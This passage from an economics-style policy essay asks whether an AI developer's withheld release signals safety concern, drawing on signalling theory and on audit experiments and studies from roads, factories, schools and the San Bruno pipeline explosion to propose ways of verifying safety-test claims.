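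In Spence's example, some job applicants produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, regardless of education. Reaching education level *y* costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has reached a level *y\** and 1 to everyone else, so reaching that level raises pay by 1. The less productive applicants won't reach it if *y\** is above 1, and the more productive ones will if *y\** is below 2. Any *y\** between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

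A costly signal is an action of this kind, which is informative because a sender without the claimed quality would find it too expensive. For a withheld model, let *L* be the profit a developer loses by waiting and *R* the value of looking careful, which may come from customers, recruits or regulators. A developer that is worried about misuse also counts the harm it expects to prevent, *H*, as a benefit. It withholds the model if L − H is less than *R*, while an unconcerned developer withholds it only if *L* is less than *R*. The decision separates the two when

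L − H < R < L

Suppose a two-month delay costs Larkfield $300 million in profit, and a worried management would value the harm prevented at $200 million. If looking careful is worth $150 million to the company, only a worried management would wait. If it is worth $400 million, any management would wait, so the delay is no evidence of concern.

Withholding a model is therefore a credible signal under two conditions. Outsiders must be able to see roughly what it costs, and the cost must be higher for a developer that does not hold the claimed concern, high enough to exceed the benefit of looking careful. A chip shortage undermines both conditions. If Larkfield's chips are already busy serving paying customers, launching a new model means taking chips from an old one, so the delay costs only the difference between what customers would pay for the two models, perhaps $50 million. Larkfield would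 then wait even if it were unconcerned, and outsiders who looked only at the new model's potential sales would greatly overestimate its sacrifice.

Spence's employers can also correct a mistaken belief about education, because they find out how productive each worker is some time after hiring. An outsider who wrongly credits a developer with a safety motive may never discover the mistake.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

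Governments face a similar problem when they want rivals to believe a threat. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to make a threat credible. A leader can sink costs by spending money up front, such as on mobilising troops, or tie hands by making a public commitment that will be embarrassing to break. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this also creates a greater risk of war.

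Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that sunk costs and tied hands differ in both timing and conditionality. The sender incurs sunk costs immediately and whatever happens, but incurs the costs of tied hands only later and only if it breaks its word. Separating the timing from the condition gives two more types. Installment costs fall due later whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs fall due immediately, but the sender can recover them by doing what it promised.

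*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the same four types to AI.

| Type of signal | When the sender pays | How the sender can avoid or recover the cost | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At once | It cannot | Large investments in facilities for testing AI |
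| Reducible costs | At once | By acting as promised | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |
| Installment costs | Later | It cannot | Continuing verification, accounting for the use of chips |
| Tied hands | Later | By keeping its word | Public commitments to test models |

Quek also ran experiments on how credible people find each type of signal. For sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, low-cost signals were no more convincing than costless ones, but high-cost signals were much more convincing. Only reducible costs increased credibility even when they were low. The experiments did not test whether people were right to believe the signals.

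A withheld release is closest to an installment cost, because the developer loses sales for as long as it waits. But the developer can end the delay at any time, and Quek notes that a sender who can stop incurring the cost may also need to tie its hands. After a two-month delay, outsiders know that Larkfield was willing to wait two months, but they have little basis for expecting a third unless it has published a condition for release. Even a published condition ties Larkfield's hands only if someone would notice a breach and penalize the developer.

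### Safety concern or chip shortage

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far a limited release should change an outsider's mind. Suppose Larkfield gives a new model to a few selected partners. An outsider thinks that a safety motive and a chip shortage are equally likely explanations for whatever Larkfield does with the model. A developer with a safety motive would choose a limited release 80 percent of the time, and one with a chip shortage would choose it 70 percent of the time. The probability of a safety motive is then

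(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.53

The outsider's estimate has moved from 50 percent to 53 percent. The signal is close to what Milgrom calls "neutral", meaning equally likely whatever the truth is. Reaching 90 percent would take 17 independent releases of this kind, and several by one company during one long chip shortage would not be independent.

A government order could also explain a limited release. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access for all users a day later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). That order became public. But suppose an outsider cannot rule out a confidential order that would make a limited release certain, and considers all three explanations equally likely. Seeing a limited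 release then lowers the probability of a safety motive from 33 percent to 32.

To tell a safety motive from a shortage, an outsider needs facts that are much more likely under one than the other, such as idle chips. A developer worried about misuse may well move its spare chips to research, so perhaps only 30 percent of such developers would have idle chips during the delay. Among developers with a real shortage, the figure might be 5 percent. Finding idle chips would then raise the outsider's probability of a safety motive from 53 percent to 87 percent.

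Turning away paying customers is informative only if the developer could have served them, because a company with too few chips turns customers away too. Whom the developer accepts is more informative. A company that is merely short of chips will usually favour whoever pays most, so a shortage is a poor explanation if Larkfield refuses a bank that offers ten times the normal price but gives free access to a small team that protects hospital computers. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was harder to interpret. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes the recipients as selected technology partners, who were supposed to strengthen their defences before attackers had similar tools. Such companies can be both sensible choices for defence and valuable customers.

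Release conditions can help show why a developer withheld a model if the developer fixes them in advance. Suppose Larkfield writes in January that it will not release the model until outside testers try and fail to get its help with a cyberattack. If Larkfield releases the model a week after the testers fail, and its supply of chips has not changed, safety is the better explanation for the delay. If the release instead follows a delivery of new chips, a chip shortage is more likely to be the reason. Outsiders can sometimes learn delivery dates from suppliers' filings. But a developer could choose a condition it expects to meet in the month the chips arrive, so the condition is informative only if the test result was in doubt when the developer set it.

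### The delay of Claude

CSET used this theory to interpret Anthropic's decision in 2022 to hold back its first Claude model until another company had released something comparable. CSET read the delay as a sign that Anthropic was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that the launch of ChatGPT appeared to set off, and it classed the lost opportunity as an installment cost. Some readers took this as advice to companies to hold products back, partly because co-author Helen Toner was on the board of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. However, the paper's stated question was how policymakers can reveal and judge intentions.

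The strength of a signal depends on what the sender expected to lose when it decided. Anthropic's delay looks like an enormous sacrifice now because ChatGPT's success showed how much the first popular chatbot was worth. It was a great sacrifice if Anthropic's managers foresaw success on that scale, but a small one if they expected a modest product with a few thousand users. Outsiders would need forecasts or board papers from 2022 to tell which they expected.

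Critics questioned whether the delay had restrained anyone. One suspected that OpenAI's staff had heard about Claude's abilities, and estimated a 30 percent or so chance that ChatGPT was developed in large part because someone had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Another commentator replied that OpenAI could have felt pressure from Claude even though Anthropic had held it back. The reply is right about motive, since a leak would not change why Anthropic waited, but it does not support the claim that waiting slowed the race.

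Another criticism is that the delay of Claude, even if it was sincere, did not commit Anthropic to holding back its next model. One sceptic argued that a company asking investors for billions of dollars is unlikely to have promised them that it will never release a product much better than its main competitor's. CSET itself warned that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that officials can misread signals when they lack the context to judge a technology.

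### How much restraint can prove

Much of the disagreement is about the 70 percent in the calculation above, the chance that a developer with no safety motive would also restrict its model. The true figure is arguably much lower. Instead of withholding its best model, a profit-seeking company with too few chips can charge more for it, sell to whoever will pay, and give older models fewer chips. Its lead is also worth most in the first months, before competitors catch up. If only 20 percent of such companies would restrict the model, a limited release would raise the probability of a safety motive from 50 percent to 80 percent. The argument that restraint is informative therefore depends largely on how unusual it is for a company to refuse money it could easily collect.

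The opposing argument is that a developer can benefit from delaying a release. Calling a model too dangerous to sell advertises its power and may please regulators. The developer can still use the model for its own research, and rivals have a harder time copying it by training on its answers. If these benefits are large enough, a developer with no safety motive would be as likely to restrict the model as a worried one, and the restriction would reveal nothing about its motives. Outsiders also hear mostly about the delays a developer chooses to announce, so, like Milgrom's salesman, it can publicize one careful launch and leave out five hurried ones.

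Evidence of restraint is stronger when outsiders can identify the money a developer refused. If a developer announces a delay without saying whether it had spare chips or rejected buyers, outsiders should change their minds only a little, because a company that would have waited anyway gets almost every benefit of looking careful. If Larkfield had the chips and a willing buyer and still declined the sale, its decision would be much harder to explain without a real concern. To show this, Larkfield would have to open its capacity records and order book, and it might have to show the same records for launches it did not delay.

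## Controlled experiments on omissions, audits and auditors

Theory predicts that people will skip hidden work when the expected penalty is smaller than the saving. Researchers have tested ideas like this by changing the rules for some people at random and comparing them with the rest. The participants in the experiments below were online volunteers, students, village officials, factories and their auditors, and teachers. None of the experiments involved an AI company.

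### Letting the clock run out

DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The Omission Strategy*, asked whether people do harm by omission because others punish it less. They recruited 225 people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. One participant, the owner, had a dollar. Another, the taker, had 15 seconds to choose between taking 10 cents of it and taking 90. If the taker did nothing, a computer program gave the taker 85 cents and destroyed the other 15, leaving the owner with nothing. Both were therefore worse off than if the taker had taken 90 cents.

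When nobody could punish the takers, 28 percent of them let the time run out, compared with 51 percent when a third participant could deduct up to 30 cents from their pay. Third parties deducted an average of 20.8 cents for taking 90 cents and 14.4 cents for letting the time run out. After these deductions, a taker would keep about 69 cents by acting and 71 by doing nothing. In a second experiment, 186 people played a version that also offered an even split, and the threat of punishment raised the share of omissions from 21 to 49 percent.

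In a follow-up to the first experiment, takers could get the 85 cents only by actively choosing it. Few did, with or without the threat, and third parties deducted 29.9 cents, almost the maximum. The same outcome cost the taker twice as much when it required a choice. A rule could use this difference by requiring a named manager at an AI company to sign a list of the safety tests the company decided not to run. The company could still skip tests, but only by a visible act.

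An obvious weakness of the experiment is that some takers may have hesitated until the 15 seconds were up because they feared punishment. The stakes were also under a dollar, although DeScioli and his co-authors argue that higher stakes would, if anything, strengthen the effect. The leniency came from bystanders, while owners rated the two ways of losing their money as about equally wrong. An AI company's injured customers may therefore be less forgiving of a skipped test than a regulator or a journalist.

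### Experts who can supply too little

A car owner who pays for a repair often cannot tell whether the car needed it. Economists call such products credence goods, and *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) includes software among them. Similarly, a customer of Larkfield cannot tell whether its new model needed two weeks of safety tests or three months.

Dulleck and his co-authors had 936 students trade for 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or serious, and only the seller could find out which. A cheap remedy cost the seller 2 units and fixed only minor problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both kinds. A buyer whose problem was fixed gained 10 units minus the price. A buyer with a serious problem who got the cheap remedy still paid the price but got nothing in return.

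The experimenters switched four conditions on and off, which made 16 versions of the market. Under liability, the seller had to supply a remedy that worked. Under verifiability, the buyer could see which remedy the seller had supplied, and the seller could charge only for that one. Under reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had met before, and under competition, they could choose among four sellers. The table gives the share of the possible gains from trade that participants achieved.

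| | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither liability nor verifiability | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Theory predicted that verifiability would work as well as liability, because sellers would choose prices that earned them the same profit on both remedies and so have no reason to supply the wrong one. Sellers hardly ever chose such prices. The most common prices were 6 for the cheap remedy and 8 for the expensive one, which gave a profit of 4 on the first and 2 on the second. With verifiability alone, sellers gave the cheap remedy to 60 percent of the buyers who needed the expensive one. Those buyers did not know which remedy they needed, even though they knew which one they were getting. Readers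 of a complete and accurate list of Larkfield's tests would be in the same position if they could not judge which dangers the model posed.

Reputation did little by itself. It helped much more in earlier experiments by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran. Dulleck and colleagues suggest this was because buyers in those experiments always found out when a seller had cheated them. In the newer experiment, a buyer with a minor problem learned nothing about how the seller would have treated a serious one. Customers of an AI company may learn even less, because accidents are rare. Competition lowered prices and increased trade but did not make sellers more honest overall.

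In this experiment, the trading software enforced liability by preventing liable sellers from supplying a remedy that failed. A real court may be unable to establish what went wrong, or whether the customer was partly to blame, and Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that strict liability is hard to impose for such reasons. The result shows how much a market gains when nobody can supply too little, but it does not show that lawsuits would achieve this.

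With none of the four conditions in place, 27 percent of sellers still supplied the right remedy in every round, and about as many always supplied the cheap one. If AI developers differ as much, some are doing all the safety work they promised without any outside check, but their customers have no good way to tell which ones.

### Pricing a road after it is built

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface dirt roads with sand, rock and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a government programme and had a 4 percent chance of a government audit. Olken randomly selected subdistricts containing 283 of the villages and raised the chance of an audit there to essentially 100 percent. Officials in those villages learned of the audit after the budgets were final but before building began.

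The officials had to account for all the money they received, so anything they stole had to appear in the accounts as materials or labour that never went into the road. Olken's engineers independently estimated what each road had cost. They dug ten 40-centimetre-square holes at random points, measured the layers of material, and scaled up the results to the road's length and width. They collected prices from suppliers and buyers outside the village and asked workers about their wages. Because some sand always blows off the truck, Olken also built four short test roads with known quantities of material to measure how much is lost without theft.

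The share of reported road spending that was missing was 27.7 percent where the audit risk was the usual 4 percent, and 19.2 percent where an audit was certain. Olken puts the average reduction at about eight percentage points, though the estimates range from about five to nine depending on the statistical method and whether they include extras such as culverts. Almost all the missing money came from officials overstating how much they had bought. They reported honest prices, which anyone could have checked with a supplier.

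A fifth of the money still disappeared when the officials knew that auditors were coming. The auditors found faults in 90 percent of the villages, but mostly procedural ones. Half of the villages had not kept their daily ledgers properly, and 17 percent had too few receipts. Villages with worse paperwork tended to have more money missing, so the evidence was relevant, but the auditors could seldom, if ever, prove theft. In the terms of the inspection game, the chance of an audit had risen to one, but the chance that it would lead to a penalty remained low. The size of the penalty seems to have mattered too. Olken estimated that only about 6 percent was missing in audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years.

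The audits also had the kind of side effect that Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model would predict. The auditors did not check whom officials hired, and relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in the others. Olken reads this as a sign that officials replaced one kind of corruption with another, but he does not consider it proved, since relatives might also be more reliable workers.

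Olken also tried having villagers do the monitoring. In some villages his team sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and in others it also added an anonymous comment form. Neither measure had a clear effect on total missing spending. The invitations did cut missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, probably because workers came to defend their own pay, while nobody had a comparable personal stake in the gravel. The comment forms reduced missing spending when schools handed them out, but not when neighbourhood heads did, apparently because the heads gave them to people likely to comment favourably on the project. Anonymous surveys of an AI company's staff could be biased in the same way if managers chose who received them. Even a fair survey might be more likely to reveal that a team had lost its promised chips than that a test had been skipped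 when nobody was responsible for running it.

An audit cost about $335 per village and reduced missing spending by about $468. However, the experiment lasted for only one project, and Olken warns that officials who meet the same auditors year after year may learn to bribe them.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Olken's auditors worked for the government, but in the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential have to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year and report the plant's emissions to the regulator. A lenient auditor can expect more customers than a strict one. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost roughly 40,000. With fees that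 low, some auditors were probably inventing measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Independent engineers then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of each auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate auditors to 52,500 for those whose readings were closest to the engineers'.

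Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. When the engineers measured the smoke themselves, they found that 59 percent did. The false readings formed a recognisable cluster just below the limit, with 73 percent of the auditors' figures between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' figures. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent.

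Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants where it was assigned at random than at plants that had hired it. This comparison is the study's best evidence that independence matters. The people, their training and their instruments were the same, so the new scheme attracting more honest auditors would not explain the difference.

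The factories also cut their pollution. Six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

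Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they cannot say how much each part contributed. Two comparisons offer hints, though neither was randomised. The pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when their pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors whose work had recently been checked also became more accurate at plants outside the scheme. The changes did not lead more plants to file audits. Roughly three in ten filed no report in a given year under either system, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them.

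### Photographs as proof of attendance

Teachers in rural India are often absent, and an inspector who visits a remote school once a month sees about one school day in twenty. In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) tested a way to monitor every day. An earlier version, *Monitoring Works*, describes the set-up. The researchers randomly chose 60 of 120 single-teacher schools and gave each teacher a camera with a tamper-proof date and time stamp. A child photographed the teacher with the pupils at the start and end of each school day. The teacher's pay depended on the number of days the photographs confirmed.

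Absence fell by 21 percentage points compared with the other schools, and the children's test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations. The scores matter because a photograph can prove only that a teacher was present, and the children would probably not have learned more if teachers had posed twice a day and done nothing in between. The cameras and the new pay were introduced together, so the comparison between schools does not show what cameras would do alone. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan concluded from a statistical model of the teachers' choices that the money had a strong effect.

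With this method, the inspector also does not have to search every place where a record might be. The school calendar shows in advance which photographs should exist, and a day without photographs earns no credit, so the teacher has to prove attendance instead of someone else having to prove absence.

### From roads and factories to software

Each field experiment exposed omissions in a different way. Olken independently estimated what the work should have cost, the Gujarat researchers ended the auditors' dependence on the factories, and the cameras produced a record, so a gap in it was evidence of an omission. An AI company could adopt parts of all three, mostly for safety tests that somebody can specify in advance.

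If Larkfield promised standard tests, an outside team could estimate the computing they require by running them on a similar model and counting the chip-hours, much as Olken built test roads. Suppose the team needs 200,000 chip-hours, and a more skilled team might need half as many and a less skilled one twice as many. If Larkfield's records show 20,000, it almost certainly skipped some of the work, but if they show 120,000, the verifier can conclude nothing, because a skilled team might have completed all the tests with that many.

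The cost of safety research is much harder to estimate than the cost of a road, because research has no agreed physical output. Too little gravel makes a road worse, and an engineer can dig it up years later to check. A research team may spend a million chip-hours on a method for detecting deception in models and find that it does not work, which leaves the finished model the same as if the team had never tried. A verifier could read the team's notes and interview its members, but two competent reviewers might disagree about whether the project needed a million chip-hours or a tenth of that.

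Olken could also average over hundreds of roads. The share of missing money had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points across villages, partly because of measurement error, and the effect of the audits was visible only in those averages. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so a verifier who wants to accuse one of them needs an estimate that is reliable for a single company.

The Gujarat reforms are easier to transfer, since they mainly changed who selects, pays and checks the auditor. Repeat measurements should be easier for software than for factories, because a factory's emissions change from day to day while a saved copy of a model stays the same. A second team can therefore test exactly the system that the first team examined, though it would need the same instructions and tools, and enough repetitions to average out the randomness in the model's answers. Because there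 are few developers, the verifier can choose at random among a company's tests instead of among companies. But a repeat test can only show that a reported result was wrong, not reveal a danger that neither team looked for.

Randomly assigning evaluators to AI companies would be more awkward. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms took part, and all of them could measure smoke and waste water by the same standard methods. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and a new evaluator needs time to learn a company's internal systems. Where auditors need such preparation, as they do with company accounts, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year. But longer assignments would also give the evaluator and the company more time to become friendly. Secrecy is another obstacle, because an AI company has better reasons than a textile plant to worry about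 what a randomly chosen evaluator might learn.

The camera method suits any named test with a deadline. Suppose Larkfield has to run 40 listed tests on every new model and send a time-stamped log of each to an outside body before release. If only 37 logs arrive, the outside body knows that three are missing without searching Larkfield's servers. Larkfield also cannot publish its best three scores and withhold the rest. However, the teachers could not change the camera's clock, whereas an AI company normally controls the computers that write its logs. Either the outside body or equipment that the company cannot alter would have to supply the time stamp.

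A log would also need a check on the quality of the work, which the children's test scores provided in India, because Larkfield could run all 40 tests carelessly. Repeating a random sample of the tests would help, but again only for tests on the list. Open-ended research has no timetable, so researchers who log nothing for a week could be either idle or thinking.

None of the five experiments examined someone who claimed credit for holding back, as a developer does when it announces a withheld release. Such a developer would gladly supply evidence like the teachers' photographs. Access logs with trustworthy timestamps could show that no customer used the model for two months and how heavily the company's own staff used it in that time, but not why the company waited.

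## Observational studies and audits from other industries

Most of what economists know about skipped safety work comes from the records of ordinary businesses rather than from field experiments, in which researchers choose at random who is audited. These records cover thousands of companies, their injuries and hundreds of millions of dollars. They are harder to interpret than experiments because companies that run short of money often differ from others in ways that also affect safety.

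### Injuries when money is short

Few companies track their spending on workplace safety, so *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) used injuries as an indirect measure. It matched a US government survey of workplace injuries from 2002 to 2009 to the accounts of 2,251 companies, which had 25,380 workplaces in the survey. About 4 in 100 workers suffered an injury each year. Cohn and Wardlaw expected companies that were short of cash to postpone safety work, because maintenance and training cost money immediately but reduce accidents slowly.

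The study compared each workplace with itself in different years. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22 percent of its assets, the injury rate at its workplaces was 5.6 percent higher the next year, and the rate of injuries that kept someone off work was 6.5 percent higher. Injury rates were not related to the company's debt in later years, which makes it less likely that the accidents caused the debt.

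Comparing a workplace with itself rules out explanations that stay constant, such as dangerous machinery that also serves as collateral for loans. It does not rule out a management that gets worse, runs up debt and lets more people get hurt. Cohn and Wardlaw did not regard this comparison as strong evidence of cause, so they also looked at three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety:

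- A 2004 law let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35. Injuries fell at companies that had such profits.
- Credit dried up in the financial crisis that began in 2007. Injuries rose at companies with a lot of debt to repay in 2008.
- Oil prices rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008. Injuries fell at oil companies' other businesses, such as chemical plants, which could share the extra cash.

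In each case, Cohn and Wardlaw compared the affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. They estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in cash flow would lower injuries by 8.4 to 11.9 percent. Each test has a weakness. In the crisis test, injuries at the two groups of workplaces were already following different trends. The oil test covered only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies. When they matched workplaces within the same industry, the tax estimate was no longer statistically significant in one of two models. A shortage of money is still the most plausible cause, because any other explanation would have to affect different companies in different years and push injuries in the expected direction each time.

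An earlier study by Randall Filer and Devra Golbe found that companies with more debt committed fewer violations of US workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw pointed out that the sample was small, and that companies may cut safety in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule. If so, an inspector could count fewer violations at a company even as its workplaces become more dangerous.

Companies may also cut safety spending to meet a profit target, even when they have plenty of cash. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80 percent said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target. The question was hypothetical and did not single out safety, but executives had little reason to exaggerate their willingness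 to make such cuts.

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injury records at companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts with those at companies that missed or comfortably beat them. The first group is more likely to include managers who did something unusual to reach the forecast. The sample was 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, according to the researchers' summary, reposted by Metroforensics (2017). About one worker in 24 suffered an injury or illness at companies that met or just beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at the others, according to OHS Insider, a trade publication. After Caskey and Ozel adjusted for other differences, the gap was 5 to 15 percent.

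Companies that beat the forecast by a wide margin had fewer injuries. This counts against the rival explanation that busy companies have more accidents, because strong demand should carry many companies well past the forecast. But the injuries were associated with heavier workloads as well as unusual cuts in discretionary spending, so some of the harm probably came from rushing rather than from skipped safety work.

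Outside pressure can worsen or improve workplace safety. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) links worse safety to lenders' interventions after a company breaks the terms of a loan. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal oversight is weak. Managers are tempted to cut corners to meet analysts' forecasts, but the analysts may also notice when they do.

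These effects are averages over hundreds of companies and would be too small to detect at any one workplace. The average workplace in Cohn and Wardlaw's data had 353 employees and therefore about 15 injuries a year. A 5.6 percent increase would add less than one injury, while chance alone would typically move the number up or down by about four. These studies give a verifier a reason to look more closely at Larkfield before a share sale or during a cash shortage, but they cannot show that Larkfield skipped anything.

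### Pollution on days without a monitor

Companies and officials may also behave differently when they know nobody is measuring. The US Environmental Protection Agency requires counties to keep fine particles in the air below a legal limit. Monitoring costs money, so many sites measure only one day in six, on dates the agency publishes before the year begins. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to estimate particle pollution around 1,193 of these sites on all six days of the cycle.

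Pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days. The difference is small but hard to explain without cheating, because neither weather nor traffic follows a six-day cycle. Zou found no gap around sites where nobody had a reason to cheat, either because they measured every day or because they measured pollutants without a legal limit. After the EPA retired a six-day monitor, pollution around it was no longer higher on the days the monitor would have been off under its old schedule.

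The gap exceeded 7 percent when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit and was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. After a monitor was retired, pollution rose on the days when it would have been running and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had apparently been reducing emissions on monitored days rather than postponing them until unmonitored days.

Local governments probably helped. They had the monitoring results and faced penalties if their county failed. Zou found that on monitored days they were about 10 percent more likely to issue a public warning asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou could establish that the schedule changed behaviour, but not which factories, if any, had reduced their emissions, because the satellite measured areas of 10 by 10 kilometres once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning.

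At sites that measured one day in three, the average gap was under 0.3 percent and not statistically significant. More frequent checks may therefore remove most of the problem, but they cost more. According to the EPA's 1993 figures, a site cost about $21,000 a year on the six-day schedule and $41,000 if it measured daily. Unpredictable dates might be cheaper, although the EPA chose a fixed cycle partly because a random one would be harder to administer.

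The official records could not have revealed the gap because they covered only the monitored days. Missing measurements can also be evidence, like the missing photographs in the Indian schools. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors stopped working at convenient times. One monitor in Jersey City took 33 percent fewer samples on days when officials had warned of bad air. The researchers examined more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

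A verifier could apply the same test to Larkfield's safety logs. Scattered gaps might be clerical errors, but gaps that cluster in the weeks before a launch would be suspicious. Even those could have an honest explanation, since staff rushing to finish the tests may forget to file the results.

### The San Bruno explosion and the money for pipelines

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies gas and electricity to much of California. On 9 September 2010, one of its large gas pipelines burst in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The explosion and fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes, and PG&E took more than an hour and a half to stop the gas. In a draft ruling, *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Regarding Alleged Violations*, administrative law judge Wetzell (2015) found 32 violations, many of which had continued for years.

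PG&E is a monopoly, so the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) sets its prices. Every few years the company forecasts what it will need for maintenance, new pipes and other work. The commission decides how much of this is reasonable, and customers pay accordingly. The decision sets how much PG&E should spend, called the authorised or adopted amount. PG&E can generally move money between uses as needs change, and until the next decision its shareholders benefit if it does the work for less.

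After the explosion, the commission's safety division hired Overland Consulting to compare PG&E's adopted and actual spending on gas transmission and storage from 1997 to 2010. The auditors took actual spending from PG&E's accounts and left out costs unrelated to pipeline safety, such as sales and billing. They treated day-to-day operations and maintenance separately from capital spending on lasting equipment.

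The adopted amounts were harder to establish because, for some years, PG&E's prices came from a settlement, and Overland had to reconstruct the spending those prices were supposed to cover. Harpster, who had managed the audit, defended the results in *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster* (2012) but accepted several corrections from PG&E's expert, Matthew O'Loughlin. The two still reached opposite conclusions about spending.

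| | Overland's revised figures | PG&E's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Operations and maintenance, 1997–2010 | $40 million under | $19 million over |
| Capital spending, 1997–2010 | $117 million under | $262 million over |
| Average return on shareholders' equity, 1999–2010 | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| Revenue beyond what the authorised return required, 1999–2010 | $435 million | $479.5 million |

Most of the disagreement concerned what PG&E was supposed to spend. Overland found that capital spending from 2008 to 2010 was $610 million, 8 percent below the adopted $662 million. O'Loughlin calculated that PG&E had overspent in those years by $275 million, or 82 percent, which implies the same total spending but an adopted amount of only about $335 million. Brattle's *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, a summary of the consulting firm's work in the San Bruno investigation, also maintains that PG&E's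 spending equalled or exceeded the authorised amounts and calls the audit deficient.

Harpster used PG&E's profits, on which the two sides nearly agreed, as a cross-check. PG&E had earned well above its authorised return, which was between 10.6 and 11.4 percent. Harpster calculated that $244 million of the surplus came from revenue above what the commission had expected. The rest would be hard to explain if PG&E had spent more than it was supposed to. This is a good argument that PG&E did not overspend by much, but it can't be used to identify which safety work, if any, PG&E left undone.

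The yearly figures are another reason for caution. Overland found that spending on operations and maintenance fell short in 12 of the 14 years, though the total shortfall was only about 4 percent. Capital spending varied much more. It was $102 million below the adopted level over the first four years and $80 million above it over the next two. An audit of only the first four years would have found a large shortfall, some of which may have come from work that PG&E postponed and later did.

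Overland also audited the smaller pipes that deliver gas to homes. Insurance Journal (2013) reports that PG&E did not use $50 million intended for these pipes over roughly a decade. The auditors had access to the company's books and blamed ineffective management but, according to Claims Journal (2013), could not say exactly how PG&E had spent the money. PG&E disputed some of the findings and said that in recent years it had spent more than it collected from customers.

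Connecting the shortfall to the explosion is harder still. The pipe that burst dated from 1956, decades before the years Overland studied, and Wetzell found violations in its construction. Better inspection might have found the defect in time. But showing that underspending caused the deaths would require knowing whether PG&E would have used another $157 million to inspect this stretch of pipe, and whether that inspection would have detected the defect.

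In the two years before the explosion, the commission's safety staff also audited PG&E's emergency procedures and found them satisfactory. Wetzell gave this little weight because a company can have satisfactory written procedures and still break the rules in practice. On the night of the explosion, gas controllers disagreed about which pipe had burst, and the mechanics who closed the valves worked out for themselves which ones to close.

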